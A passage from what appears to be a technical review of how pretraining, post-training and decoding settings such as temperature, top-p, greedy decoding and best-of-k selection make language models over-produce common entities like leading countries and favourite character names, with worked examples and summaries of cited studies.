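Changing the prompt can recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues recommend verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, along with their probabilities. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical reply to any request, and that the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list. In creative writing, this method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. For Tulu, a 70-billion-parameter model, diversity under direct prompting fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference training, but verbalized sampling kept it at about 15%.

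To see whether the probabilities resemble those in training text, the researchers asked two models to list all 50 American states with a probability for each. They compared the answers with the states' shares in RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million web documents. The table gives the KL divergence, where zero is a perfect match.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| One state at a time | 0.542 | 0.759 |
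| A list of all states | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| All states with probabilities | 0.139 | 0.150 |

The list contains every state once, so 0.438 is the distance for an even spread. The stated probabilities reduce it by about two thirds. This is a good result, but it covers only one question, and RedPajama is a stand-in for these models' training text. A model might also do well by using the states' populations rather than the frequencies it learned in pretraining. The proof that accompanies the method shows that a reply of this kind can express the original distribution, but not that a model's reply will do so accurately.

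If the only aim is variety, asking the model for probabilities adds little. On 40 questions with many valid answers, direct requests produced about 10% of the possible answers, requests for a list produced 64%, and verbalized sampling produced 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all answers, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling.

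For character names, Mozo Quesada and colleagues combined the idea with placeholders. A model first writes the story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities, and a program draws one set. The average collision probability fell from 7.3% to 0.8%. Placeholders without the probabilities gave about two thirds of that improvement. Favourite names persisted, and in one Qwen model Elara remained the most common throughout a run of 209 stories, at 9% to 12% of characters. Rejecting names that had already become frequent lowered the average collision probability to 0.4%. The researchers say the strictest version over-disperses names, repeating them less often than human fiction does.

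## Whether training itself makes common entities too likely

The models in the two country studies had no post-training that could have skewed them towards particular countries. If they over-produced common countries relative to their training text, the cause must be decoding or pretraining. Examining a model's probabilities, or sampling at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, isolates the effect of pretraining.

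There is a simple reason to expect no overall sharpening. Suppose the last layer of a model adds an adjustable constant to each token's score before turning the scores into probabilities. At each position in the training text, the derivative of the error with respect to token i's constant is p_i − 1 if i comes next and p_i if it doesn't, where p_i is the model's probability for i. At the lowest error these derivatives add up to zero, so

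sum of p_i over all positions = number of times i occurs

*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) uses this condition to check small models for bias. If a model gave "France" 20% more probability overall than its frequency warrants, training could reduce the error by lowering a single constant. Many models lack such constants, but a large network can probably make a similar correction with its other parameters.

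The condition applies to an average over human-written contexts, so a model can meet it while giving France too much probability in some contexts and too little in others. The condition also does not cover cases where the model is continuing its own earlier text.

An older claim that models over-emphasise common words is based on a different measurement. Dudy and Bedrick (2020), in *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?*, looked at four models' top guess for each next word and found that the models correctly predicted surprisingly few infrequent words. A model with perfect probabilities could fail in the same way, because a rare word is seldom the most likely one.

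### Learning a language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, which makes it hard to say whether a model has learned it. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got round this by making a language of their own. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 from scratch on 1.5 million web sentences, sampled from it at a temperature of 0.85, and treated the result as an artificial language in which they could compute the probability of any sentence. New models then learned this language from a million of its sentences. Some were GPT-2 models and one was an LSTM, an older type of network. For each of 500,000 further sentences x, the researchers computed

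error(x) = ln P_learner(x) − ln P_language(x)

The learners gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. Any imperfect learner underestimates on average, because the average error in log probability over sentences drawn from the language equals minus the KL divergence, and the KL divergence is never negative. The informative results are how the shortfall grows with rarity and where the missing probability went.

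LeBrun and colleagues found no overestimation of common sentences, which is where the missing probability should have gone if training sharpened the distribution. They then garbled the test sentences with up to 30 random edits each, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The learner they tested on the resulting 15 million strings gave too much probability to the heavily garbled ones. It also gave too much to random strings of tokens. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that models tend to spread probability too evenly over possible sentences, which is closer to over-dispersion than to amplification.

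As learners trained on more data, up to 30 million freshly sampled sentences, the error fell and then levelled off. Models pretrained on real text showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on the artificial language. Sentence length explains part of the error, because rare sentences tend to be long and small errors add up over many tokens. But the shortfall in long sentences was larger than expected from the average error per token.

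The learners were small by current standards. Most had the same architecture as the model that defined the language, which should have made their task easier. LeBrun and colleagues also caution that their artificial language probably has less structure than a natural one.

### Why sentences are not entities

An entity's share is the total probability of all sentences that mention it, including garbled ones. Suppose 1% of sentences in a language mention Uganda, and a learner gives each of them only 70% of its proper probability. Uganda's share falls to 0.7% if the missing 0.3 percentage points go to strings that don't mention it, but stays at 1% if they go to garbled sentences about Uganda. Rare sentences are also not necessarily about rare entities, since an odd remark about the United States may be far less likely than "I live in Uganda".

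LeBrun and colleagues did not count names, so their study can't show whether training makes common country names too likely. It is still evidence against the idea that training generally moves probability from the tail of the distribution to the head. If some of the misplaced probability falls on random tokens, rare names may even get slightly too much probability.

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) varied how common the words in its test sentences were, and every base model it tested gave lower probability per word to sentences with rarer words. This is not evidence of amplification either, because a model that reproduced its training text perfectly would do the same. To show amplification, a study would have to find that probability falls faster than word frequency.

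### What larger base models do when they write

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, provide evidence from much larger models. They had base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the entropy of each model's probabilities during generation with its average error on the human-written continuations. The two would be equal if the model matched human text perfectly.

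The entropy of the generated text was too high, and the gap grew as the text got longer. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally draws an unusual token, which leaves it with a context unlike those it was trained on, and its predictions then become less certain. Larger models were only slightly better on prose. If the gap shrinks with more data at the rate Cao and colleagues consider typical, cutting it to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

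Most tokens are not names, so a text can be too varied in its wording and still keep mentioning the United States. Even so, base models sampled without a cut-off or lowered temperature drift towards too much variety, which matches the direction of LeBrun and colleagues' result.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

Skobelev and colleagues asked whether supervised training inherently favors common or rare outputs. They used the collision ratio R, which compares the sum of squared shares in the output with the same sum in the target.

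Imagine training many models, each on its own random sample from a target with shares p_i. Model shares q_i differ from one run to the next, and their average is p_i + b_i, where b_i is the bias for entity i. For any varying quantity, the average of its square is the square of its average plus its variance. The average collision probability is therefore the sum of (p_i + b_i)² plus V, the variances of all the shares added together. Multiplying out the square and dividing by the target's collision probability C gives

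average R = 1 + (V + sum of b_i² + 2 × sum of p_i b_i) / C

Variance and squared bias can only raise the ratio. The last term, which Skobelev and colleagues call alignment, can raise or lower it. Alignment is positive when models tend to give too much probability to entities that are common in the target, and negative when they tend to give them too little.

The five imaginary countries from the section on measures show how this works. A is the target, B is a sharpened version of A, and D is a flattened version. The table covers three learners: one always turns A into B, one always turns A into D, and one copies the shares it finds in 20 random mentions. The table divides each part by C.

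| Learner | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sharpens A to B | 0 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 1.20 |
| Always flattens A to D | 0 | 0.07 | −0.27 | 0.80 |
| Copies 20 mentions | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 1.13 |

The copying learner's excess is the small-sample effect described earlier, with the training text as the small sample. A different sample would over-represent different countries, so the learner doesn't systematically favour common ones. It exactly reproduces the country frequencies in the 20 mentions it learned from, so a ratio above 1 relative to a wider population can arise without any amplification of the training text. Doubling the number of relevant examples halves this learner's excess, but neural networks share what they learn across contexts and needn't follow this rule.

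Skobelev and colleagues tested the split on two artificial languages, training 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes for each language. When the models started from random parameters, the alignment term was negative at every sample size, meaning the models had not yet assigned likely tokens their full probability. With the least data, this made the output over-dispersed. At most larger sizes, variance and squared bias outweighed the alignment term, and the output was too concentrated.

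In the other case, the researchers first trained the models to favour 32 tokens common in the target language, which should have encouraged amplification. Alignment was positive only for samples of about 2,300 to 21,500 sequences, where it made up at most 31% of the excess concentration. Most of the excess came from variance and squared bias, neither of which shows that common tokens gained probability.

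### How far a well-trained model can be off

The study also proves a limit on the gap in collision probability:

|C(output) − C(reference)| ≤ √KL

Here KL is the divergence from the reference to the model, which equals the model's average error minus the lowest possible average error. A collision involves two independent draws, and the divergence between pairs of draws is twice that between single draws. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in any event's probability to the square root of half the divergence, so the collision probabilities of the model and the reference differ by at most the square root of KL. As the model's error approaches the lowest possible, its concentration must therefore approach that of the reference.

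The limit is too loose to rule out moderate amplification. The KL divergence from A to B is 0.026, and its square root, 0.16, is nearly three times the actual gap of 0.056. The limit would allow a model that close to A to have a collision ratio anywhere from 0.42 to 1.58. The limit is even weaker for whole texts, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.02 per token, a text of 50 tokens reaches a limit of 1, which every pair of distributions satisfies.

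### Fine-tuning on the target itself

The other two experiments used human data and four small assistants, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each survey prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then asked a question and listed the possible answers. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the answers with how often real respondents from the same group chose each one. For programming, they had each model write 32 Python programs per problem and measured how similar the programs were in structure, since two long programs almost never match exactly. The table gives the median ratios before fine-tuning.

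| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies | Python programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.64 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 0.84 |

The larger Qwen model's survey answers were too uniform, and its programs were too varied. The programming figures are less reliable because the models ran with different default settings and only 13.5% of the larger Qwen model's outputs were valid Python. Still, a single model can evidently err in opposite directions on different tasks.

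Fine-tuning on human answers moved the survey ratios close to 1. With more than about 3,000 examples, the ratios for all twelve combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of 1. Very small amounts of data could make the ratio worse. They raised the smaller Qwen model's ratio on the General Social Survey from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered. With all the data, the programming ratios ended between 0.92 and 1.00.

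A model could have a ratio of 1 and still favour the wrong answers, so the researchers also compared the share of each answer. The median total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, fell from 0.32–0.76 before fine-tuning to 0.06–0.11 after it. The models had learned which answers were common as well as how concentrated the answers should be.

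These experiments started from assistants, so the high starting ratios may come from post-training rather than pretraining. The experiments do show that next-token training can correct concentration when the examples come from the desired distribution. This is compatible with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that OLMo lost diversity during supervised fine-tuning, because the examples in that case came from only two other models. Fine-tuning moves a model towards the distribution of its examples, and those examples would have their own imbalance between countries.

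### Frequency as a shortcut

A model can match the overall shares and still name common entities in the wrong places. Chan and colleagues studied this with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They trained models with 163 million parameters on text from OLMo 2's collection, mixed with a small amount of text containing correct comparisons. At regular intervals during training, they tried to predict a model's choices from the two countries' relative frequency in the training text so far, their order in the question, and their true sizes.

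Early in training, frequency best predicted which country the model chose. This effect peaked after about 200 of 7,560 training steps and had faded by step 1,000. Models then tended to pick whichever country came first, or whichever came last, and learned to compare areas only if the training text contained enough examples.

To find out whether unequal mentions caused the early phase, Chan and colleagues selected passages so that all countries appeared about equally often. This lowered the Gini coefficient of country mentions from 0.77 in the original collection to below 0.1. The preference for frequent countries became much weaker. As they acknowledge, the selection also changed what the text was about, but the result is still good evidence of a causal link.

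The small models trained on ordinary text never completely lost the preference. Late in training, they were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country. In the first saved version of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 kinds of comparison. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or earlier item, where the more frequent entity is usually wrong. By the end of the main stage of pretraining, other factors had mostly replaced frequency as the best predictor.

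*Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) found a similar effect in grammar. It tested whether small models trained on about 10 million tokens preferred a correct sentence to an incorrect one. The models were up to 13.7 percentage points more accurate when the correct sentence had the more frequent words than when it had the less frequent ones. The paper attributes this to the training objective, but that objective also penalises any overall surplus of common words.

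Both can be true if a model falls back on overall frequency when it can't use the context. Suppose three quarters of the relevant sentences in a text name France, the rest name Brazil, and the context always determines which. A model recognises the context half the time and otherwise uses the overall shares. On average, it gives France a probability of 87.5% where France is right and 37.5% where Brazil is right. Across the whole text, France still averages exactly 75%. But someone who prompts the model equally often about each country will find France in 62.5% of the answers instead of 50%.

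The prompts in the country study named every country equally often, so such a fallback could have raised the share of leading countries even if the models had learned the overall shares perfectly. This is an inference, since Chan and colleagues made models choose between two given names and did not measure which names the models mention freely.

### Very rare tokens

Kar describes how training itself can amplify the gap. Training pushes a token's score down slightly each time the token doesn't appear, and up by a lot when it does. Plain gradient descent adds these pushes together, and they balance when the token's predicted probability equals its frequency. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each push by a running average of recent push sizes. This average jumps when a rare token appears, which shrinks the upward push, and then decays, which enlarges the downward pushes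 that follow.

The size of the effect depends on

κ = (1 − β₂) / (f × B)

where f is the token's frequency, B is the number of tokens per training step, and β₂ is a setting that controls how slowly the running average forgets. For a simplified optimiser and a token that appears at regular intervals, the probability settles at κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)) times the frequency. This is 77% at κ = 1, 22% at κ = 5 and 3% at κ = 10. When tokens arrive at random, the shortfall at high κ is larger.

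In a small language model trained with Adam and β₂ = 0.95, tokens that occurred less than once in 20 steps typically ended up with about 7% of their proper probability. Tokens that occurred at least once per step gained about 4%. Raising β₂ to 0.999 brought the rare tokens back to 94%.

Countries are mentioned far too often for this effect to matter in large-scale pretraining. Luxembourg appears 6.8 million times in OLMo 2's collection of roughly four trillion tokens, or about seven times per training step of the 7-billion-parameter model. With β₂ = 0.95, this gives κ = 0.007. κ reaches 1 only for tokens that occur fewer than about 50,000 times in the whole collection. Many obscure people, papers and villages are that rare, but their names usually consist of several tokens that are each common. Kar tested only small synthetic problems and leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large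 models. The effect is more likely in fine-tuning, which uses far fewer tokens per step.

### How much training can explain

None of these studies shows pretraining widening the overall frequency gap between countries as common as France and Brazil, which agrees with the low erasure score of 0.08 for GPT-NeoX against its own training text. Pretraining can plausibly make a model name a common country where the context calls for another, and it may give extremely rare tokens too little probability. It does not explain the overuse of a name like Elara, which was rare in the pretraining text.

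Researchers could test this directly with an open model such as OLMo. They could hold back some documents from the training collection, give the base model the openings of those documents, and sample continuations at a temperature of 1 without excluding unlikely tokens. They could then compare how often each country is mentioned in the model's continuations and in the real ones. Any consistent difference would come from what the model had learned and how its errors build up as it writes, not from a decoding rule that favours likely tokens.

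## How decoding widens the gap

The five imaginary countries from the section on measures show how much decoding can widen the gap even when the model's probabilities match the training text. Their shares in the training text, A, are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Suppose that each name is a single token and that, whenever a country name comes next, the model gives the five names exactly these probabilities.

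### Temperature and truncation

If two names have probabilities p and q, sampling at temperature T changes the ratio between them from p/q to

(p/q)^(1/T)

In the shares A, the most common country is 8 times as likely as the rarest. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 changes these to the shares B, where it is about 19.5 times as likely. Large ratios grow more than small ones. A ratio of 2 to 1 becomes 2.7 to 1, while the ratio of 65 to 1 between China and Luxembourg in OLMo 2's training text would become about 390 to 1.

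A low temperature makes rare names rarer without removing them, but top-p sampling does remove them. With p = 0.9, the program adds up the shares in A from largest to smallest (running totals 0.40, 0.65, 0.85, 0.95), passes 0.9 at the fourth country and drops the fifth. If it applies a temperature of 0.7 first, it adds up the shares in B instead (0.48, 0.73, 0.91) and drops the two rarest.

The table compares these settings with greedy decoding and with a procedure that draws five names and keeps the most likely one. The last row gives the collision ratio against A.

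| Country | Plain sampling (A) | T = 0.7 (B) | Top-p 0.9 | T = 0.7, then top-p 0.9 | Greedy | Likeliest of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | under 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | under 0.001 |
| Collision ratio | 1 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.44 | 3.64 | 3.11 |

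Decoding removes more entities from longer lists. If mentions of 200 countries follow Zipf's law, the most common country gets 17% of them. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes the 89 rarest countries. If a temperature of 0.7 is applied first, the same cutoff leaves only about 35 countries, and the most common one gets 41% of the mentions.

Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens, can be stricter still. According to *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), the sampling settings for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, combine a top-k of 20 with a top-p of 0.95. With these settings, the model can start a country's name with at most 20 different tokens at any given point. Under Zipf's law, the 20 most mentioned countries would have 61% of the mentions before the cut and 100% after it.

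### Greedy decoding and varied prompts

In a given context, greedy decoding produces the most likely name every time. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) shows the effect on simulated mental health patients. In 15 of 48 combinations of model and patient group, between 20% and 80% of answers at the default settings fell on one side of a treatment threshold. At temperature 0, all the answers for each of these combinations fell on the same side.

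Varied prompts soften the effect, because the most likely name depends on the context. Suppose half of all sentences give no hint of the country and follow A. The other half point to one of the five countries, each equally often, and the model gives that country a probability of 0.60 and the others 0.10 each. Plain sampling then produces overall shares of 0.30, 0.225, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.125. Greedy decoding gives the leading country a share of 0.60, because the model picks it in every sentence without a hint and every sentence that points to it. The other four get 0.10 each.

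The most common country's share doubles. The second most common loses more than half of its share, while the rarest loses only a fifth. Under greedy decoding, a country's share depends on how often it is the most probable option, so a country that is never the most probable never appears in the output.

Greedy decoding is still sensible for questions with one right answer. When a sentence contains no hint, always naming the leading country is right 40% of the time, while sampling from A is right 27.5% of the time. *Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations* (2024) found the same trade-off in a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Greedy decoding gave the smallest errors for individuals, while higher temperatures tended to bring the distribution of answers closer to the population's.

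### Names that share a first token

Many names consist of several tokens, and temperature acts on each token separately. Suppose a model is about to name one of four countries, and "South" is a token of its own. The table compares sharpening the probabilities of whole names, sharpening token by token, and drawing two names and keeping the more probable one.

| Name | Model's probability | Whole names, T = 0.5 | Token by token, T = 0.5 | Likelier of two |
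|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| South Korea | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| South Africa | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| South Sudan | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

France is the most likely name, but "South" is the most likely first token, with a total probability of 0.60. Sampling token by token at a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "South" to 0.69 and the probability of "Korea" after "South" from 0.50 to 0.64, so South Korea becomes more likely than France. Greedy decoding would name South Korea every time.

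Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature is not equivalent in general to sharpening the distribution over whole sequences. Lowering the temperature favours tokens that lead to several moderately likely continuations, while sharpening whole sequences favours tokens that lead to a few very likely ones. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) constructs a distribution for which no choice of temperatures, even a different one for each token, reproduces the sharpening of whole sequences.

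The size of this effect depends on how a model splits names into tokens. Names that share a first token pool their probability on that token, which can prevent some fairly rare countries from losing share. South Africa, for example, keeps its share of 0.20 in the table. "United" similarly pools the probabilities of the United States, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. A model can also continue "I live in" with a phrase that names no country. Many such phrases start with the token "a", so a low temperature may reduce how often the text names any country.

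### Choosing among several samples

Some systems generate several responses and keep one. If a system keeps the likeliest of k draws, name i wins with probability

S_i^k − S_(i+1)^k

where S_i is the combined share of name i and all rarer names. The leading country in A loses only if all the draws miss it. With five draws the chance of that is 0.6^5, or 8%, so its share rises from 40% to 92%.

This selection favours France in the table because, unlike a low temperature, it compares whole names. The country study's perplexity filter, which kept the five most likely sentences in each group, works in a similar way. A system that selects by quality instead of probability favours common names only if its ratings favour them, as with the rewards used in post-training.

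### When sampling adds no skew

At a temperature of 1, with no truncation and no penalty on repeated words, the program draws each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. As Karan and Du note, the finished text is then a draw from the model's own distribution over whole texts. If the program also doesn't select among finished texts, the expected share of every entity is what the model's probabilities imply, no matter how many tokens its name has. Actual shares still vary by chance, but this variation doesn't systematically favour common entities.

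If text sampled in this way is still lopsided, the cause lies in the model. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) had Llama and Mistral assistants continue news and Wikipedia articles and answer questions from an online forum, all at a temperature of 1. They compared the generated text with the human originals on properties such as readability and sentence complexity. For most properties, the generated text had a narrower distribution, with a shorter tail of unusual values.

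Rare words show a similar pattern. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares human documents with Llama 3's rewrites of them, measuring how steeply word frequency falls with rank. In one collection of forum answers, the slope for the 2,000 most common words fell from 1.06 in the human text to 0.95 in the rewrites, while the slope for rarer words rose from 1.65 to 1.85. The rewrites thus used common words more evenly, but frequency fell faster among rare words. The steeper slope for rarer words appeared at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 in all three collections tested, so a low temperature cannot be the only cause. Post-training is a plausible cause because both studies used assistants, but neither study counted entities.

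### Early evidence from word ranks

By 2019, researchers were using the effects of decoding to detect generated text. In *GLTR*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) ranked every word of an article by the probability GPT-2 gave it in context. The generated articles came from GPT-2, either at a temperature of 0.7 or with a top-k of 40, and from a *Washington Post* system that writes reports on sports and elections. Human-written articles used words outside the model's top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as the generated ones. Showing these ranks as colours raised students' accuracy in spotting generated text from 54% to 72%.

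Much of this difference follows from the settings, since a top-k of 40 excludes every word that the model ranks below 40th. But a word that is rare overall can still rank high in context. For example, "Uganda" may well be the top prediction in a sentence about Kampala. The study therefore shows that decoding removes words that are surprising in context, which is weaker evidence that it removes rare entities.

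The tool also drew attention to a generated story that kept repeating the name Pérez where a human writer would have switched to "he", and such repetition inflates a count of mentions.

### A news recommender that decodes greedily

Ishihara's news study combines greedy decoding with training on very unequal data. Ishihara continued the training of Llama 3 8B, an assistant from Meta, on about 20 million reading sessions from January 2023 on Nikkei Online, a Japanese subscription news service. In each session, a reader opened at least three articles, and the session was written as a sequence of their titles. Given one title, the trained model generated the next by greedy decoding.

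The output had only about a fifth as many distinct titles as the reference. Entropy fell from 9.15 to 7.17, so the effective number of titles shrank by a factor of about seven if the entropy is in nats, or about four if it is in bits.

The reference contains only the article that readers most often opened after each title. A model that had learned readers' behaviour perfectly would produce almost exactly this reference under greedy decoding, apart from the effect of shared first tokens. Greedy decoding alone can't explain the drop in entropy, so the model's errors must have contributed.

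Greedy decoding may have magnified those errors considerably. Suppose that after unfamiliar titles the model spreads its probability over many articles and gives one popular article 3%, slightly more than any other. The model would suggest that article after 3% of such titles with plain sampling, but after all of them with greedy decoding. One title occurs 25,840 times in the model's output. It is a garbled version of a popular headline about whether the brain reacts before people make a choice, and the model produced it after reports on Chinese New Year travel and on job cuts at Twitter.

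Ishihara's explanation is that the model memorises popular titles because they occur more often in the training text, and then suggests them after many different prompts. Ishihara measured memorisation by counting how many characters at the start of each generated title matched the reference, and by scoring the overall similarity in spelling. The two measures had correlations of 0.30 and 0.33 with the logarithm of a title's frequency in the sessions, and of 0.20 and 0.31 with the logarithm of its frequency in the output.

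These correlations are modest, and memorisation may not cause the concentration. If a model suggested the same popular title after every prompt, its output would match the reference wherever that title was the right answer. The title would then get a high memorisation score just because the model always suggested it.

Ishihara tested this explanation by retraining the model without repeated target titles. This nearly doubled the number of distinct titles and lowered the correlation between spelling similarity and output frequency from 0.31 to 0.04. But entropy rose only from 7.17 to 7.22, so most of the concentration remained.

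The retraining used only 193,860 sessions, about a hundredth of the original data, and far fewer training steps. The model's exact matches with the reference fell from 2,461 to 81. Either the lack of repetition or the lack of data could explain the changes. Ishihara notes that a proper test would need a random sample of the same size with the repeats left in, but the original logs are no longer available.

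The study used greedy decoding throughout, so it also can't separate the effect of memorisation from that of greedy decoding. Ishihara chose greedy decoding to examine the model's most likely continuation, and lists it as a limitation along with the use of a single reference title. Sampling from the same model at a temperature of 1, and comparing the output with all the articles that readers opened next, would show how much of the concentration is already in the model's probabilities.

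### Experiments that vary the settings

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B at ten temperatures. They gave the model a list of 300 American airports and asked where a described traveller would fly, with a probability for each destination. From a temperature of 0.1 to 1.0, the average number of distinct destinations rose from 30.5 to 41.8, and the share of the top five fell from 57% to 49%.

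The change is small because the model wrote out the probabilities itself. If it had named one airport per response, it would have chosen the most likely one almost every time at a temperature of 0.1. Asking for a whole distribution therefore makes the result depend less on decoding, although many airports never appeared.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked 22 models to recommend physicists at temperatures from 0 to 2. Higher temperatures made the lists less consistent and less accurate but barely changed their diversity, measured as the mix of genders and ethnicities that the researchers inferred from the names. A model could therefore have recommended a wider range of physicists without its lists becoming more diverse by this measure.

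When models write stories, the effect of temperature depends on the stage of training. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested versions of OLMo at five temperatures and four top-p values. Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature had an appreciable effect only on the version after supervised fine-tuning, where a measure of similarity among the model's own stories fell from 99.2 at a temperature of 0.2 to 76.9 at 1.0. The paper's explanation is that post-training distorts a model's probabilities so much that changing the temperature has little effect.

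If one option has a probability of 99% at a temperature of 1 and the only alternative has 1%, the more likely option has 99.9% at a temperature of 0.7 and still has 95.5% at 1.5. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that temperature also adds limited variety to word associations. At a temperature of 1, one Qwen model gave fewer than five different responses to every cue word, and none of the models matched the variety of 100 people at any temperature tested.

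Karouzos and colleagues compared how decoding and post-training affect diversity of meaning. Lowering the Olmo 3 base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 and raising its top-p from 0.7 to 0.95 reduced this diversity by 11%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced the Think version's by 62%. Both pairs of settings restrict sampling, so 11% probably understates how much diversity the second pair removes compared with unrestricted sampling.

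Some tests that find no effect of temperature could not have detected amplification. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B choose between pairs of countries and found nearly the same ranking of 15 countries at every temperature from 0 to 1. This is expected because lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the options for a single token without changing their order.

### Settings in use and the cost of looser sampling

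How much skew decoding adds depends on the service and the software. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that the GPT model it tested allows only a temperature of 1.0, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also accept lower values. According to *Many Solutions, One Answer*, open models differ at their recommended settings, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sampling from the full distribution and Qwen3-1.7B cutting off the tail. Users who run an open model themselves can change these settings.

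Moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 1 does not necessarily reduce accuracy. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked four open models 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge at both settings. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point.

At temperatures above 1, errors can increase sharply. Suppose a vocabulary contains 10,000 tokens that make no sense at a given point, each with a probability of one in ten million, and the five countries share the rest. At a temperature of 1, the senseless tokens have a combined probability of 0.1%. At 1.5 this rises to about 12%, enough to ruin almost any paragraph. At 0.7 it falls to about two in a million, which helps explain why developers like low temperatures.

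Experiments show the same steep decline. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, raising the temperature by 0.5 cut the share of valid answers by 87 percentage points for an OLMo model and 91 for gpt-oss-20b. The same increase made no difference for Qwen3-1.7B, probably because the program had already removed the low-probability tokens. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) discarded more than 70% of open models' responses at a temperature of 1.5, mostly because of formatting errors, and found most models incoherent at 2.0.

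Generating several responses doesn't necessarily make up for the quality lost at a high temperature. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tested an assistant with 3 billion parameters on 120 open-ended prompts. A temperature of 1.5 lowered the quality of its responses by 0.81 points out of 10, and voting among several responses recovered only 0.17 points.

### Remedies

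Raising the temperature can in principle undo sharpening. Sampling from B at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, restores A exactly. But a higher temperature also makes senseless tokens more likely, and a favourite such as Elara keeps its rank because temperature doesn't change the order of the options.

Min-p sampling makes higher temperatures safer by dropping every token whose probability is below a set fraction of that of the most likely token. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold in A is 0.04, so min-p removes the senseless tokens but keeps all five countries, the rarest of which has a probability of 0.05. But in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, randomising how a problem was presented broadened the answers by 27 to 34 percentage points more than raising the temperature with min-p did.

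Changing the language a model reasons in also increases the diversity of its output. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that mixing languages at a temperature of 1.0 produced about as much diversity as English alone at 2.0. But more diversity doesn't guarantee that entities appear in the right proportions, since reasoning in French, for example, might favour France.

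A more targeted remedy is to sample more randomly only where the model names an entity. The placeholder method for character names comes close to this, since the model writes the story first and a program then draws the names. It works better for characters than for countries, because moving a story from France to Fiji means changing more than the country's name.

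## What current systems show: cited papers, default countries and recommended products

Users of current assistants see the combined effect of pretraining, post-training and decoding. To judge whether that effect favours common entities, researchers need to know what people chose in the same situation. Scholarly references provide the best record, because every published paper lists the works its authors chose to cite, and databases count each work's citations.

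Reference lists also approximate training text better than news does. If the training text contains the research literature, a paper with 1,000 citations appears in it about 1,000 times or more, and a model that reproduced these frequencies would cite each paper about as often as people do. The match is inexact because training text also contains textbooks, blogs and course notes, which probably mention famous papers even more.

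*Galactica* (2022), which introduced a language model for science, reports that the distribution of papers the model cited came closer to the real one as the model grew. This early result is consistent with models reproducing the frequencies in their training text rather than amplifying them. Studies of general-purpose assistants, however, have found a clear preference for famous papers.

### Reference lists for published papers

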